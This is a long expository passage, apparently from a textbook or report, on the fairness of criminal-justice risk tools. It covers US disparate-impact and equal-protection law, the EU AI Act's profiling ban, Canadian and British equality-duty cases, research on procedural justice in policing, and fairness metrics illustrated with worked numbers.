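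Modern risk tools leave race out, so complaints about race usually concern *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.

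An impact case about employment now has three steps. The worker shows that a practice has an unequal effect, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative with a smaller effect. The third step would suit algorithms well, since a researcher can run another tool on the same past cases and see whether it predicts as accurately with a smaller gap between groups. But *Griggs* rests on an employment statute, and no equivalent statute covers American criminal courts in general.

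An unequal effect on racial groups does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, challenged a verbal test that they failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that they also had to show a discriminatory purpose. The Court worried that otherwise many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws would be open to challenge, because they burden poor people more than rich people and so burden Black people more on average.

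Three years later the Court made the requirement stricter, holding that officials must have chosen a policy "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on the group. A county that adopts a tool knowing it will flag a larger share of Black defendants has therefore not violated the Constitution if it wanted the tool for some other reason.

### Why statistics did not save Warren McCleskey

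A Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. Defendants received death sentences in 11 percent of the cases with a white victim and in 1 percent of those with a Black victim. After Baldus adjusted for 39 other variables, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

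In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically sound but upheld the death sentence by five votes to four. McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority said that statistics could support an inference of intent in hiring cases, where fewer factors are relevant and the employer can explain the pattern. But a different jury hears each capital case, considers innumerable factors and cannot be called to explain its verdict. Criminal justice also depends on discretion, so the majority wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that someone had abused it. The majority also feared similar challenges to every kind of sentence, which Justice Brennan's dissent called "a fear of too much justice".

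Some of these reasons apply poorly to a risk tool. A tool applies one set of weights to everyone, and the county that adopted it can explain its choice. Researchers can also measure the disparity a tool produces far more precisely than Baldus could measure disparity among hundreds of juries.

But a defendant would still have to prove discriminatory purpose, and that may be even harder when the decision relies on a tool. A developer who leaves out race and chooses inputs because they predict arrest has a neutral explanation for every point in the score. The defendant would have a case if, say, emails showed that the developer had included postcodes to catch more Black defendants, but such evidence must be rare.

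The intent requirement is close to Elizabeth Anderson's view that equality limits the reasons on which a state may act. It does not help someone who objects to the result. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion in *McCleskey*, told his biographer after he retired that he would change his vote if he could. Legislatures can set a different standard. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to challenge charges and sentences without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

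### May an agency set different cut-offs by race?

Suppose a county flags every defendant who scores 5 or 6. It later reviews 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who were not arrested again after release. It had flagged 300 of the Black defendants and 120 of the white defendants, so the false positive rate was 30 percent for Black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants. Of the 300 flagged Black defendants, 120 had scored 6. If the county had flagged Black defendants only at 6 and kept the cut-off at 5 for white defendants, both rates would have been 12 percent.

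Some people think justice requires equal error rates, but a county that tries to equalize them by setting a different threshold for each race faces a legal difficulty. If a white man and a Black man both score 5, the county flags only the white man, solely because of race. He has a claim of disparate treatment and doesn't need to prove a hidden purpose, because the county's rule explicitly uses race.

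Supporters of separate cut-offs could answer that the two men are not alike. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, a Black defendant's score of 5 may reflect the same behaviour as a white defendant's 4, so a single cut-off would treat different cases alike. The Wisconsin court accepted a similar argument about sex in *Loomis*.

This is a serious argument, but it doesn't quite support the county's policy. It supports correcting a score by as much as the data overstate a person's offending, and that correction need not make the error rates equal. The argument could also backfire. If a state may use race whenever race makes predictions more accurate, it could justify raising Black defendants' scores when a tool underpredicts their arrests, which strict scrutiny also protects against.

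A county could also defend separate cut-offs as a remedy for discrimination. The Supreme Court allows governments to use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. If a court had found that the county's police made unlawful stops in Black neighbourhoods for ten years, the county could point to that finding and not just to social injustice in general. Even so, a judge would ask why the county could not delete the arrests that resulted from those stops, which would help the people affected without classifying anyone by race.

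The case for separate cut-offs became much weaker in June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "[e]liminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The Court objected that the programmes had goals too vague to measure, counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point.

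The county does better than Harvard on the first objection, because a false positive rate is easy to measure, but it has trouble with the others. The white man who scored 5 would have escaped the flag if he had been Black. The county can reply that bail is not a competition for a fixed number of places, so leniency towards one man takes nothing from another, but the white man is still worse off because of his race. The county would also be assuming that every Black defendant's score needs the same allowance, whatever his own history with the police. It could promise to stop once a single cut-off gave equal rates, but that might never happen. The Court has also long condemned "racial balancing", and a judge could easily describe matching error rates that way.

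The admissions ruling was about universities, so applying it to bail is an inference. But separate cut-offs by race would very probably be unlawful in an American court. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race.

The county could still reduce the gap by raising the cut-off for everyone, no longer counting minor arrests, predicting only violent offences, or responding to a flag with a text-message reminder instead of jail. It is less settled whether the county may choose among these options *because* of their racial effects. In 2024 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld a race-blind admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although critics said the school board adopted it to change the racial mix. A county that measured racial effects and then chose the same rule for everyone would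 be much safer legally than one that used separate cut-offs by race. The 2023 ruling allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race affected his life. By analogy, a judge could probably consider a defendant's evidence that discriminatory policing had inflated his record.

### What remains of disparate impact in late 2026

Until recently, a federal rule on disparate impact applied to police and courts. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as many police forces and court systems do. Justice Department regulations extended this to neutral policies with an unjustified racial effect. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private citizens could not sue under that part of the regulations, which left enforcement to the federal government.

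Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), the order revoked earlier presidential approval of the Title VI impact regulations, told agencies to make enforcing them a low priority and instructed the attorney general to begin repealing or amending them.

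In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the White House argued that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional because it requires institutions to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. This argument has some force where an employer or agency fears a lawsuit and decides that the safest course is to equalize outcomes across racial groups. But an unequal outcome alone was never enough for an employer to lose a *Griggs* case, since the employer could defend a practice that the job required. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accused the administration of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

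In a final rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. It argued that the change brought the regulations closer to the statute's original meaning and avoided constitutional problems. The law firm Pillsbury, in *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule*, pointed out that the department had ended provisions more than 50 years old without first inviting public comment. Pillsbury also saw a tension between the rule and the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its regulations in June 2026.

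A police force that adopts a tool with a large racial disparity therefore no longer risks a Justice Department case under Title VI for the disparity alone. The department can still act against intentional discrimination. Neither the order nor the new rules can repeal a statute, so applicants for police jobs can still bring disparate-impact claims under employment law. Some states also have their own laws, so an American's ability to challenge a risk tool's unequal effects now depends a good deal on where they live. Illinois, for example, lets people sue state and local governments over policies with a racially disparate impact.

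### What Europe bans

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how dangerous their uses are, and bans a few uses altogether. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. According to the Act's preamble, the presumption of innocence means that officials should judge people by what they have actually done, not by predictions based only on characteristics such as their nationality, address, number of children, debts or type of car.

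The ban is narrower than a ban on predictive policing. Suppose detectives want to solve and prevent burglaries:

- They may not use an AI system to rank residents as likely burglars from their debts, addresses and cars.
- If camera footage already links a man to a burglary, they may use AI to support their own assessment of his involvement. The Act makes an exception for human assessments already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.
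- The ban generally doesn't cover a forecast of which streets burglars will target next, because the forecast is about places. It could still apply if police used the forecast to score the people who live there.
- They may use a system that estimates a convicted burglar's risk of reoffending from his record together with other information, since it does not rely solely on profiling. The Act classes systems like this as high-risk.

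A tool like COMPAS, which combines criminal history with answers from an interview, would probably count as high-risk rather than banned. Much depends on the word "solely", so a vendor might try to escape the ban by adding a token fact about past conduct. A simple checklist may fall outside the Act altogether, even if it has the same effect on a defendant, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that only follow rules people wrote.

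Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use these systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for the listed high-risk uses, which include law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

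So in late 2026 the ban applies, but most duties for tools that remain lawful do not. Police are still subject to an older EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which restricts decisions based only on automated processing and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion.

### Two courts that asked for evidence about groups

McCleskey had strong evidence of a disparity but lost because he could not prove intentional discrimination. Courts in Canada and Britain have ruled against public bodies without proof of intent or even of a disparity, because officials had not done enough to check whether their tools worked equally well for different groups.

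Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. To assess whether he was a psychopath and how likely he was to reoffend, the prison service used five tools developed and tested on mostly non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged open questions and promised an outside opinion, but never got one. In June 2005 it closed his complaint, saying that a review was under way.

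A Canadian statute requires the federal prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers scores from the tests used to assess prisoners' risk, as well as the service's records. Two of the nine judges agreed with the government that it covers only record-keeping. Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, won because the service had known for years about concerns that the tests were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners and had done no research on the question. He did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. If the service wanted to keep using the tests, it would have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might then have to change or abandon them.

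The majority also told prison officials to stop assuming that identical treatment is always fair. This directly challenges formal justice, which risk tools are good at providing, because the same score may not be equally good evidence about two different prisoners.

But Ewert lost his constitutional claims. His own expert thought the tools were probably affected by cultural bias but could not say whether it was slight or severe. This evidence was enough to show that the service should have investigated, but not that the tools were arbitrary or had led to harsher treatment. His only remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law, which did not overturn any decision about him. To challenge one, he would have to start a new case.

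Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty applies to how an authority makes its decisions and does not require a particular outcome. Bridges claimed that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, without claiming that it was biased.

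The police produced figures from 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false. An officer found that 98 percent of the people in correct alerts and 98.5 percent of those in false alerts were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), did not accept this as an answer, because nobody knew the ethnic make-up of everyone who had walked past the cameras.

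A rough calculation shows why that matters. The officer's percentages mean that about 205 of the 208 false alerts were for white people and 3 were for others. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people and 99.5 percent were white, the software would have wrongly flagged 3 of the other 500 people, about three times the rate for white people. If only 90 percent were white, it would have wrongly flagged 3 of the other 10,000, about an eighth of the rate for white people. The alerts alone therefore don't show which group the software wrongly flagged at a higher rate. The police could not recover the missing figures because they deleted the images of unmatched people almost immediately to protect their privacy. To compare the error rates, they would have had to test the software separately.

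The police also pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people make mistakes too, especially in identifying strangers, and that the police could not learn whether the software was biased by checking individual matches. The lower court had stressed that there was no evidence of bias in this software. The appeal judges thought this put "the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make authorities look for such evidence. The manufacturer's refusal to disclose details of its software for commercial reasons did not help the police's case either. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the court responded to a trade secret only by requiring a written warning to the judge.

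The Canadian duty arose from a specific, long-standing doubt about the accuracy of certain tools. The British duty applies before a policy begins and for as long as it lasts, even if nobody has yet questioned the product. It also binds any public authority that uses risk scores or crime forecasts. But neither court chose a fairness metric or said how large a gap between groups would be acceptable. A police force could test its software thoroughly, find a gap, consider it seriously and use the software anyway. It would have met the equality duty, though someone could still sue it for discrimination.

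The equality duty also depends on someone raising it in court. In April 2026, the High Court of Justice upheld the facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Officers had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Carlo, a privacy campaigner, argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras. Bridges had also won with this argument, but the judges found London's rules much tighter than those in South Wales.

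Thompson and Carlo did not bring a claim under the equality duty, and their more general concerns about discrimination did not persuade the judges. Page observes that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered (*The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, 2026). In November the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

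## How do social scientists study justice?

The High Court upheld the policy under which London police stopped Shaun Thompson. Social scientists study two questions that the ruling didn't settle: whether the people stopped think such stops are fair, and whom officers stop most often. They do so in two fairly separate traditions. Psychologists and criminologists mostly use surveys and experiments to measure justice as people perceive it. Many sociologists instead study how institutions work and who bears the harm, whatever the people involved believe.

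### Control over the hearing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker started the first tradition in the 1970s with mock trials. In one experiment, students played rival firms in a business game, and one firm was accused of spying on the other. In the adversarial hearings, each side had its own lawyer, who chose and presented its evidence. In the others, a single investigator presented the evidence for both sides. The students rated the adversarial hearings fairer and more satisfying, whether they won or lost.

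Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is the chance to choose and present the evidence. People in a dispute were willing to let a judge decide if they kept control of the process. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because presenting their own evidence gave them a better chance of a fair result.

People seem to value a hearing partly as a sign that the authority takes them seriously, and not only as a chance to influence the decision. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a production target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than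 those who never spoke.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed six rules that people use to judge a procedure. Robert, Pierce and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations*, list them in a review of research on fairness at work:

- *Consistency*: the procedure is the same for everyone and stays the same over time.
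- *Bias suppression*: the decision-maker has no personal stake or prejudice.
- *Accuracy*: the decision rests on correct information.
- *Correctability*: someone can reverse a mistake.
- *Representativeness*: the people affected have their concerns heard.
- *Ethicality*: the procedure respects ordinary moral standards, for instance by avoiding deception.

An outsider can check some of these without asking anyone how they feel, such as whether a missed court date is on the right person's record.

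Tom Tyler, the psychologist who did most to bring this research into policing, used a shorter list. People want *voice* (a chance to give their side), *neutrality* (decisions based on facts and rules), *respect*, and signs that the authority has *trustworthy motives*. An officer who stops a driver can try to show all four, even if she gives him a ticket, by explaining why she stopped him, listening to him and thanking him for his time.

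Researchers who study workplaces also separate distributive from procedural fairness. Their main theory of distributive fairness, which J. Stacy Adams developed in the 1960s, is that rewards should match contributions, an idea similar to Aristotle's proportions. They add a third kind, *interactional* fairness, which covers whether the organisation treats people with respect and gives them adequate explanations. A defendant could accept his bail conditions and how the judge set them, yet still resent an official who sneered at him. Tyler lists respect under procedural justice, so police researchers tend to measure procedural and interactional fairness together.

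Of 25 papers on AI and fairness at work that Robert and colleagues reviewed, 18 dealt with distributive fairness.

### From fair treatment to obeying the law

Police chiefs became interested in this psychology because Tyler linked it to crime. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, a report on a Scottish trial, sets out the argument in two steps. First, someone whom an officer treats fairly is more satisfied with that officer and cooperates more on the spot. Second, fair treatment improves the person's view of the police in general. It raises the police's *legitimacy*, which social scientists define as people's belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed. On this argument, people who hold that belief go on to cooperate with the police and break fewer laws.

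Tyler's original evidence was a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. Residents who saw the authorities as more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought police were to catch them. Most of the offences he asked about were minor, such as speeding, littering and illegal parking.

If the argument is right, police can reduce crime by treating people better and can rely less on threats. A presidential task force on policing adopted the idea in 2015. Researchers had already begun testing it in the field.

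### Two trials at the roadside

Queensland police routinely set up roadblocks and breath-test every driver. The standard test takes less than half a minute and involves almost no conversation. In 2009 and 2010, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadblocks, half to the usual routine and half to a longer script covering Tyler's four elements. Officers using the script told drivers that police had chosen them at random, explained the danger of drink-driving, asked for their ideas about crime prevention and thanked them. These officers had a ten-minute briefing before each shift.

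Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer than other drivers did. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an entry in a US government directory of evaluated programmes, 17.4 percent of drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5 percent of the others. But the survey recorded only whether their views had changed, not whether they had improved or worsened.

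The other effects were small. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, report standardised differences of 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.07 for compliance, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Compliance here meant drivers' own reports that they had done as the officer asked during the stop, which is little evidence of whether they obeyed the law later. Drivers returned only 13.2 percent of the 21,000 questionnaires.

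In the Scottish trial, researchers tried to repeat the result over the winter of 2013–14 and got the opposite. They put Scotland's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to give drivers key messages and a leaflet. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with how those officers behaved fell compared with the control group. The messages had no significant effect on the legitimacy of the police.

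Differences between the two settings may explain this. Scottish police cannot breath-test drivers at random, so their stops were longer and more varied, and many officers already explained themselves and tried to put worried drivers at ease. A checklist may have made good conversations more stilted. The response rate was also only 6.6 percent, and 39 percent of the replies came from drivers stopped by two units. Still, the trial gives agencies reason to doubt that adding a few sentences to an encounter will make people feel fairly treated.

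### A week of training in three cities

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a much stronger intervention. They picked 40 residential street segments that were crime hot spots in each of three US cities (Tucson, Cambridge and Houston) and randomly divided them into two groups. They also matched 28 patrol officers in pairs and randomly assigned one officer from each pair to 40 hours of procedural justice training, which included role-play and practice scenarios. The other officers had half a day of training on hot-spot tactics. Each group of officers then patrolled its own group of hot spots for nine months.

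Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions. The trained officers gave people more voice, acted more neutrally and showed more respect. They were rarely disrespectful, while the other officers scored about seven times as high on disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests.

Recorded crime was 14 percent lower in their hot spots than in the others during the experiment. This figure may overstate the difference in crime, because police write the incident reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports. Weisburd and colleagues point out that the estimated effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where police made few arrests in either group of hot spots. But residents' calls to the police about crime, which do not depend on officers' reports, did not differ significantly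 between the two groups.

The surveys of residents fit the theory badly. People in the trained officers' hot spots became less likely than those in the other group to say that police harassed people or used too much force on their street. The evidence on force is weak, because the researchers tested only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold for significance. Residents' ratings of procedural justice and legitimacy barely changed. "Our findings do not support the overall process model of police legitimacy," *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* concludes. If the training did reduce crime, it apparently didn't do so by changing what residents thought of police authority.

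One possible reason is that residents kept meeting other police. The trained officers supplied only about half of all police time in their hot spots, and untrained officers answered many of the emergency calls. The trial also can't separate the effect of the training from that of supervisors' instructions. Supervisors encouraged the trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, unlike the other officers, whose only goal was to reduce crime. Some of the fall in arrests may be due to those instructions.

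### Was correlation taken for cause?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had not shown that fair treatment by police makes people obey the law. They accepted that people who say the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate, and that those who see the police as legitimate tend to report breaking fewer laws.

This could happen without fair treatment causing anything. Suppose an officer stops two drivers and treats them identically. One grew up in a family that trusted the police. She remembers the officer as polite, thinks the police deserve obedience and rarely breaks the law. The other has a brother whom police once beat. He remembers the same officer as cold, thinks less of the police and has less regard for the law. In a survey of many such drivers, all three attitudes would be strongly correlated, even though every officer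 behaved the same way.

Tyler replied in the same year that experiments and other causal studies from different fields gave police enough reason to go ahead with reform, according to *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017). Employers and tax offices also exercise authority, so evidence from those settings has some relevance to policing.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, replied that their criticism went beyond a shortage of randomised trials. They think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, history and neighbourhood, so one courteous stop is unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that legitimacy has much to do with serious crime, because most people think robbery is wrong whatever they think of the police. That fits Tyler's Chicago evidence, which was mainly about offences that many people don't consider wrong.

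Other researchers read the experiments more favourably. Posch's doctoral thesis, which used the Scottish trial and several online experiments, found that the perceived fairness of an encounter does affect legitimacy. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, says that rigorous experiments have identified a causal link between the two. The evidence is less clear in a review of 28 studies of police training, described in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*. People who dealt with trained officers had 47 percent higher odds of reporting fair treatment and 62 percent higher odds of complying or cooperating. The estimate for legitimacy was about as large, at 58 percent, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant, so it is consistent with either a worthwhile effect or none.

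The first step of Tyler's argument now has reasonable support. Good training changes how officers behave, and people usually notice. The second step, that a fair encounter leads people to see the police in general as legitimate and that this reduces crime, remains doubtful. Nagin and Telep still want police to treat people fairly, because they think it has social value whether or not it reduces crime.

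### Justice as a property of institutions

Sociologists in the second tradition study what institutions do to people over years, and to whom, rather than asking people what they think. This can reveal patterns that a survey about politeness would miss. Becky Pettit and Bruce Western estimated in 2004 that 20 percent of Black American men born in the late 1960s had been to prison by their early thirties, compared with 3 percent of white men. Among Black men who had not finished high school, the figure was close to 60 percent. Pettit and Western argued that prison had become a normal stage of life for those men, much as college or military service was for others.

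Many of these sociologists also object to the way statisticians usually handle race. The standard method is to treat it as one attribute of a person, like height, and test whether it makes a difference when everything else is held constant. In an invented example that illustrates their concern, a court deals with 100 Black and 100 white defendants. The judge jails half of those with an earlier arrest and a tenth of those without one, whatever their race.

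| | Earlier arrest | No earlier arrest | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 60 | 40 | 34 of 100 |
| White defendants | 20 | 80 | 18 of 100 |

Suppose Black defendants in a city go to jail almost twice as often as white defendants, but the gap disappears when a researcher holds earlier arrests constant. She may report that race had no effect. That is a fair conclusion about the judge's decisions. But if most of the extra arrests came from heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods, the arrests are one of the ways race affects people's lives in that city, and holding them constant removes the effect she was looking for.

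In 2019, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann took the argument further, saying it's a mistake to imagine changing a person's race while leaving the rest of his life the same. In her view, being Black in America consists largely of a position in a system of housing, schooling, policing and stereotype, so holding all of that constant leaves little to call race. She thinks we need a theory of what the racial category means and which treatment is unfair before we can learn anything about discrimination from statistics.

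Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues applied similar ideas to algorithms in 2020, in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They argued that developers treat racial groups as fixed and interchangeable, even though governments and other institutions created the categories and ranked them. Data on race are also less reliable than they look, because a police officer may record one race for a man who would give another. Which record is better depends on the research question. The officer's impression matters more in a study of whom police stop, while the man's own answer may tell us more about his family and community.

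Defenders of the standard method point out that an experimenter can change what a decision-maker believes about someone's race, even though she can't change the person's race. For example, she can put different names on identical files, which is enough to detect a biased official. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested a compromise that treats race as a bundle of things, including skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and studies the effects of each part that can vary.

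The critics also need racial categories, as Pettit and Western did to count who went to prison. But anyone who compares groups has to say which differences they held constant and why, because that choice can determine whether an injustice shows up in the results. Someone judging an individual official will want to adjust for earlier arrests, while someone judging the whole system won't, because the system produced those arrests.

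### How people judge decisions by algorithm

Psychologists have also studied whether people think it fair for an algorithm to make or influence decisions in policing and the courts. They mostly use vignettes, which are short invented scenarios, but a recent study of ordinary traffic stops gives a reason for caution about this method. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,003 US adults read vignettes about a police stop. Participants who read about better treatment by the officer rated police legitimacy higher, but they were not more willing to comply. Placebo tests and participants' explanations of their answers then revealed several problems with concluding that fair treatment had caused the difference. For instance, a reader may fill in details about the driver or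 the neighbourhood that the vignette never mentioned.

With that caution, people tend to prefer a human decision-maker, though the strength of that preference varies. In a 2024 study, Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail or bank loans. Each decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, shown with figures for its results, including its false positive rates for white and minority defendants. When the figures were equal, people leaned towards the human. This preference came from those who expected humans to do better in real life, while a smaller group expected algorithms to do better and leaned towards them. Both groups wanted much the same results from a human as from an algorithm.

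Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap in 2022, with people rating human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. An AI judge that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. In Britain, Zoë Hobson and colleagues reported in 2023 that people thought a police decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. But people who read about an algorithm making a successful decision became more supportive of police using algorithms in general.

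People agree less about what a fair algorithm would do. In a 2020 experiment, Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people to compare pairs of bail algorithms that each did well on one measure and badly on another. More people wanted equal false positive rates across racial groups than wanted equal accuracy. But on every trade-off, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the less popular option, so an agency can't decide which algorithm is fair just by asking the public.

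These experiments also share a serious limitation, which is that almost all participants are reading about somebody else's case. A person jailed for three weeks because of a score may judge it quite differently from someone filling in a short questionnaire.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

People can feel that a process treated them fairly even when it wronged them. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) gives the example of Garry McCarthy, a keen supporter of procedural justice who became Chicago's police superintendent in 2011. He summed up the idea as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". He wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain the reason for each stop, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded street stops roughly tripled in his first two years.

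Thacher objects that this leaves out the main question about police power, which is when officers should use it. A courteous explanation doesn't give an officer grounds for a search. If it makes people go along with a stop that should never have happened, it is closer to manipulation than to justice. He contrasts Chicago with Milwaukee, where the police also increased traffic stops but told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and to minimize searches. That policy limited what police did to people as well as how they did it. It did not settle whether the stops were justified, and in 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union sued, alleging that many were unlawful.

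Supporters of procedural justice answer that it requires officers not only to be polite but also to consider the facts carefully and keep their biases out of the decision. Those are real demands, but a driver who can tell whether an officer was polite can't easily tell whether she met them.

People can also feel unfairly treated when they were treated fairly. A defendant may get an accurate score, a careful hearing and the right decision, and still believe the judge was against him. If he has good reason to distrust the courts, his reaction is understandable, but it isn't evidence about this particular decision.

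An agency that tracks only satisfaction could therefore improve its figures without correcting any errors. Suppose a county gave every defendant a friendly five-minute talk about his risk score just after the judge ruled. If defendants reacted like the students who commented on their target too late to change it, many would think the process fairer. But the shoplifter with another man's missed court date on his record would still go back to his cell, and his record would still be wrong.

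## Which fairness metrics are there, and which idea of justice does each express?

A *fairness metric* is a numerical test of whether an algorithm treats groups or individuals alike in some stated respect. A county needs one to find out whether its risk tool makes more mistakes about one group than another, because a survey of defendants can't measure that. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness metrics, and a tool can pass one and fail another on the same data.

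### One tool, two groups

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a court releases all of them. Within two years, police rearrest 500 from group A and 300 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 150 | 90 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 150 | 90 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 350 | 610 |
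| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the formulas below, P(flagged | A) is the share of group A that the tool flagged. Any further condition after the bar narrows the group, so P(flagged | no new arrest, A) is the share flagged among members of group A who had no new arrest.

- *Demographic parity*: the tool flags the same share of every group, or P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B). Here it flags 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, so it fails.
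- *Equal false positive rates*: people with no new arrest are equally likely to have a flag in every group, or P(flagged | no new arrest, A) = P(flagged | no new arrest, B). The rates are 30 percent (150 of 500) and about 13 percent (90 of 700), so the tool fails.
- *Equalized odds*: false positive and false negative rates are both the same in every group. This adds the condition P(not flagged | new arrest, A) = P(not flagged | new arrest, B). The false negative rate is 30 percent in both groups (150 of 500 and 90 of 300), but the tool still fails because of its false positives.
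- *Equal predictive value*: a flag is right equally often in every group, or P(new arrest | flagged, A) = P(new arrest | flagged, B). The tool passes, because 350 of 500 and 210 of 300 are both 70 percent.
- *Calibration*: a given score corresponds to the same observed rate of new arrests in every group. For every score s, P(new arrest | score s, A) = P(new arrest | score s, B).

Calibration is stricter than equal predictive value because it applies to low scores too. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores, this tool is not calibrated, because police rearrested 30 percent of unflagged people in group A and 13 percent in group B. A judge who reads "not flagged" as "safe to release" will therefore be wrong more than twice as often about group A.

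A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the false positive rates are far apart because group A has a higher base rate. More people in group A are flagged, so the same 30 percent of wrong flags comes to 150 people instead of 90. Group A also has fewer people without a new arrest, 500 instead of 700, so the wrongly flagged people are a larger share of those without one. The next section contains a proof that no imperfect tool can equalize all these rates when base rates differ.

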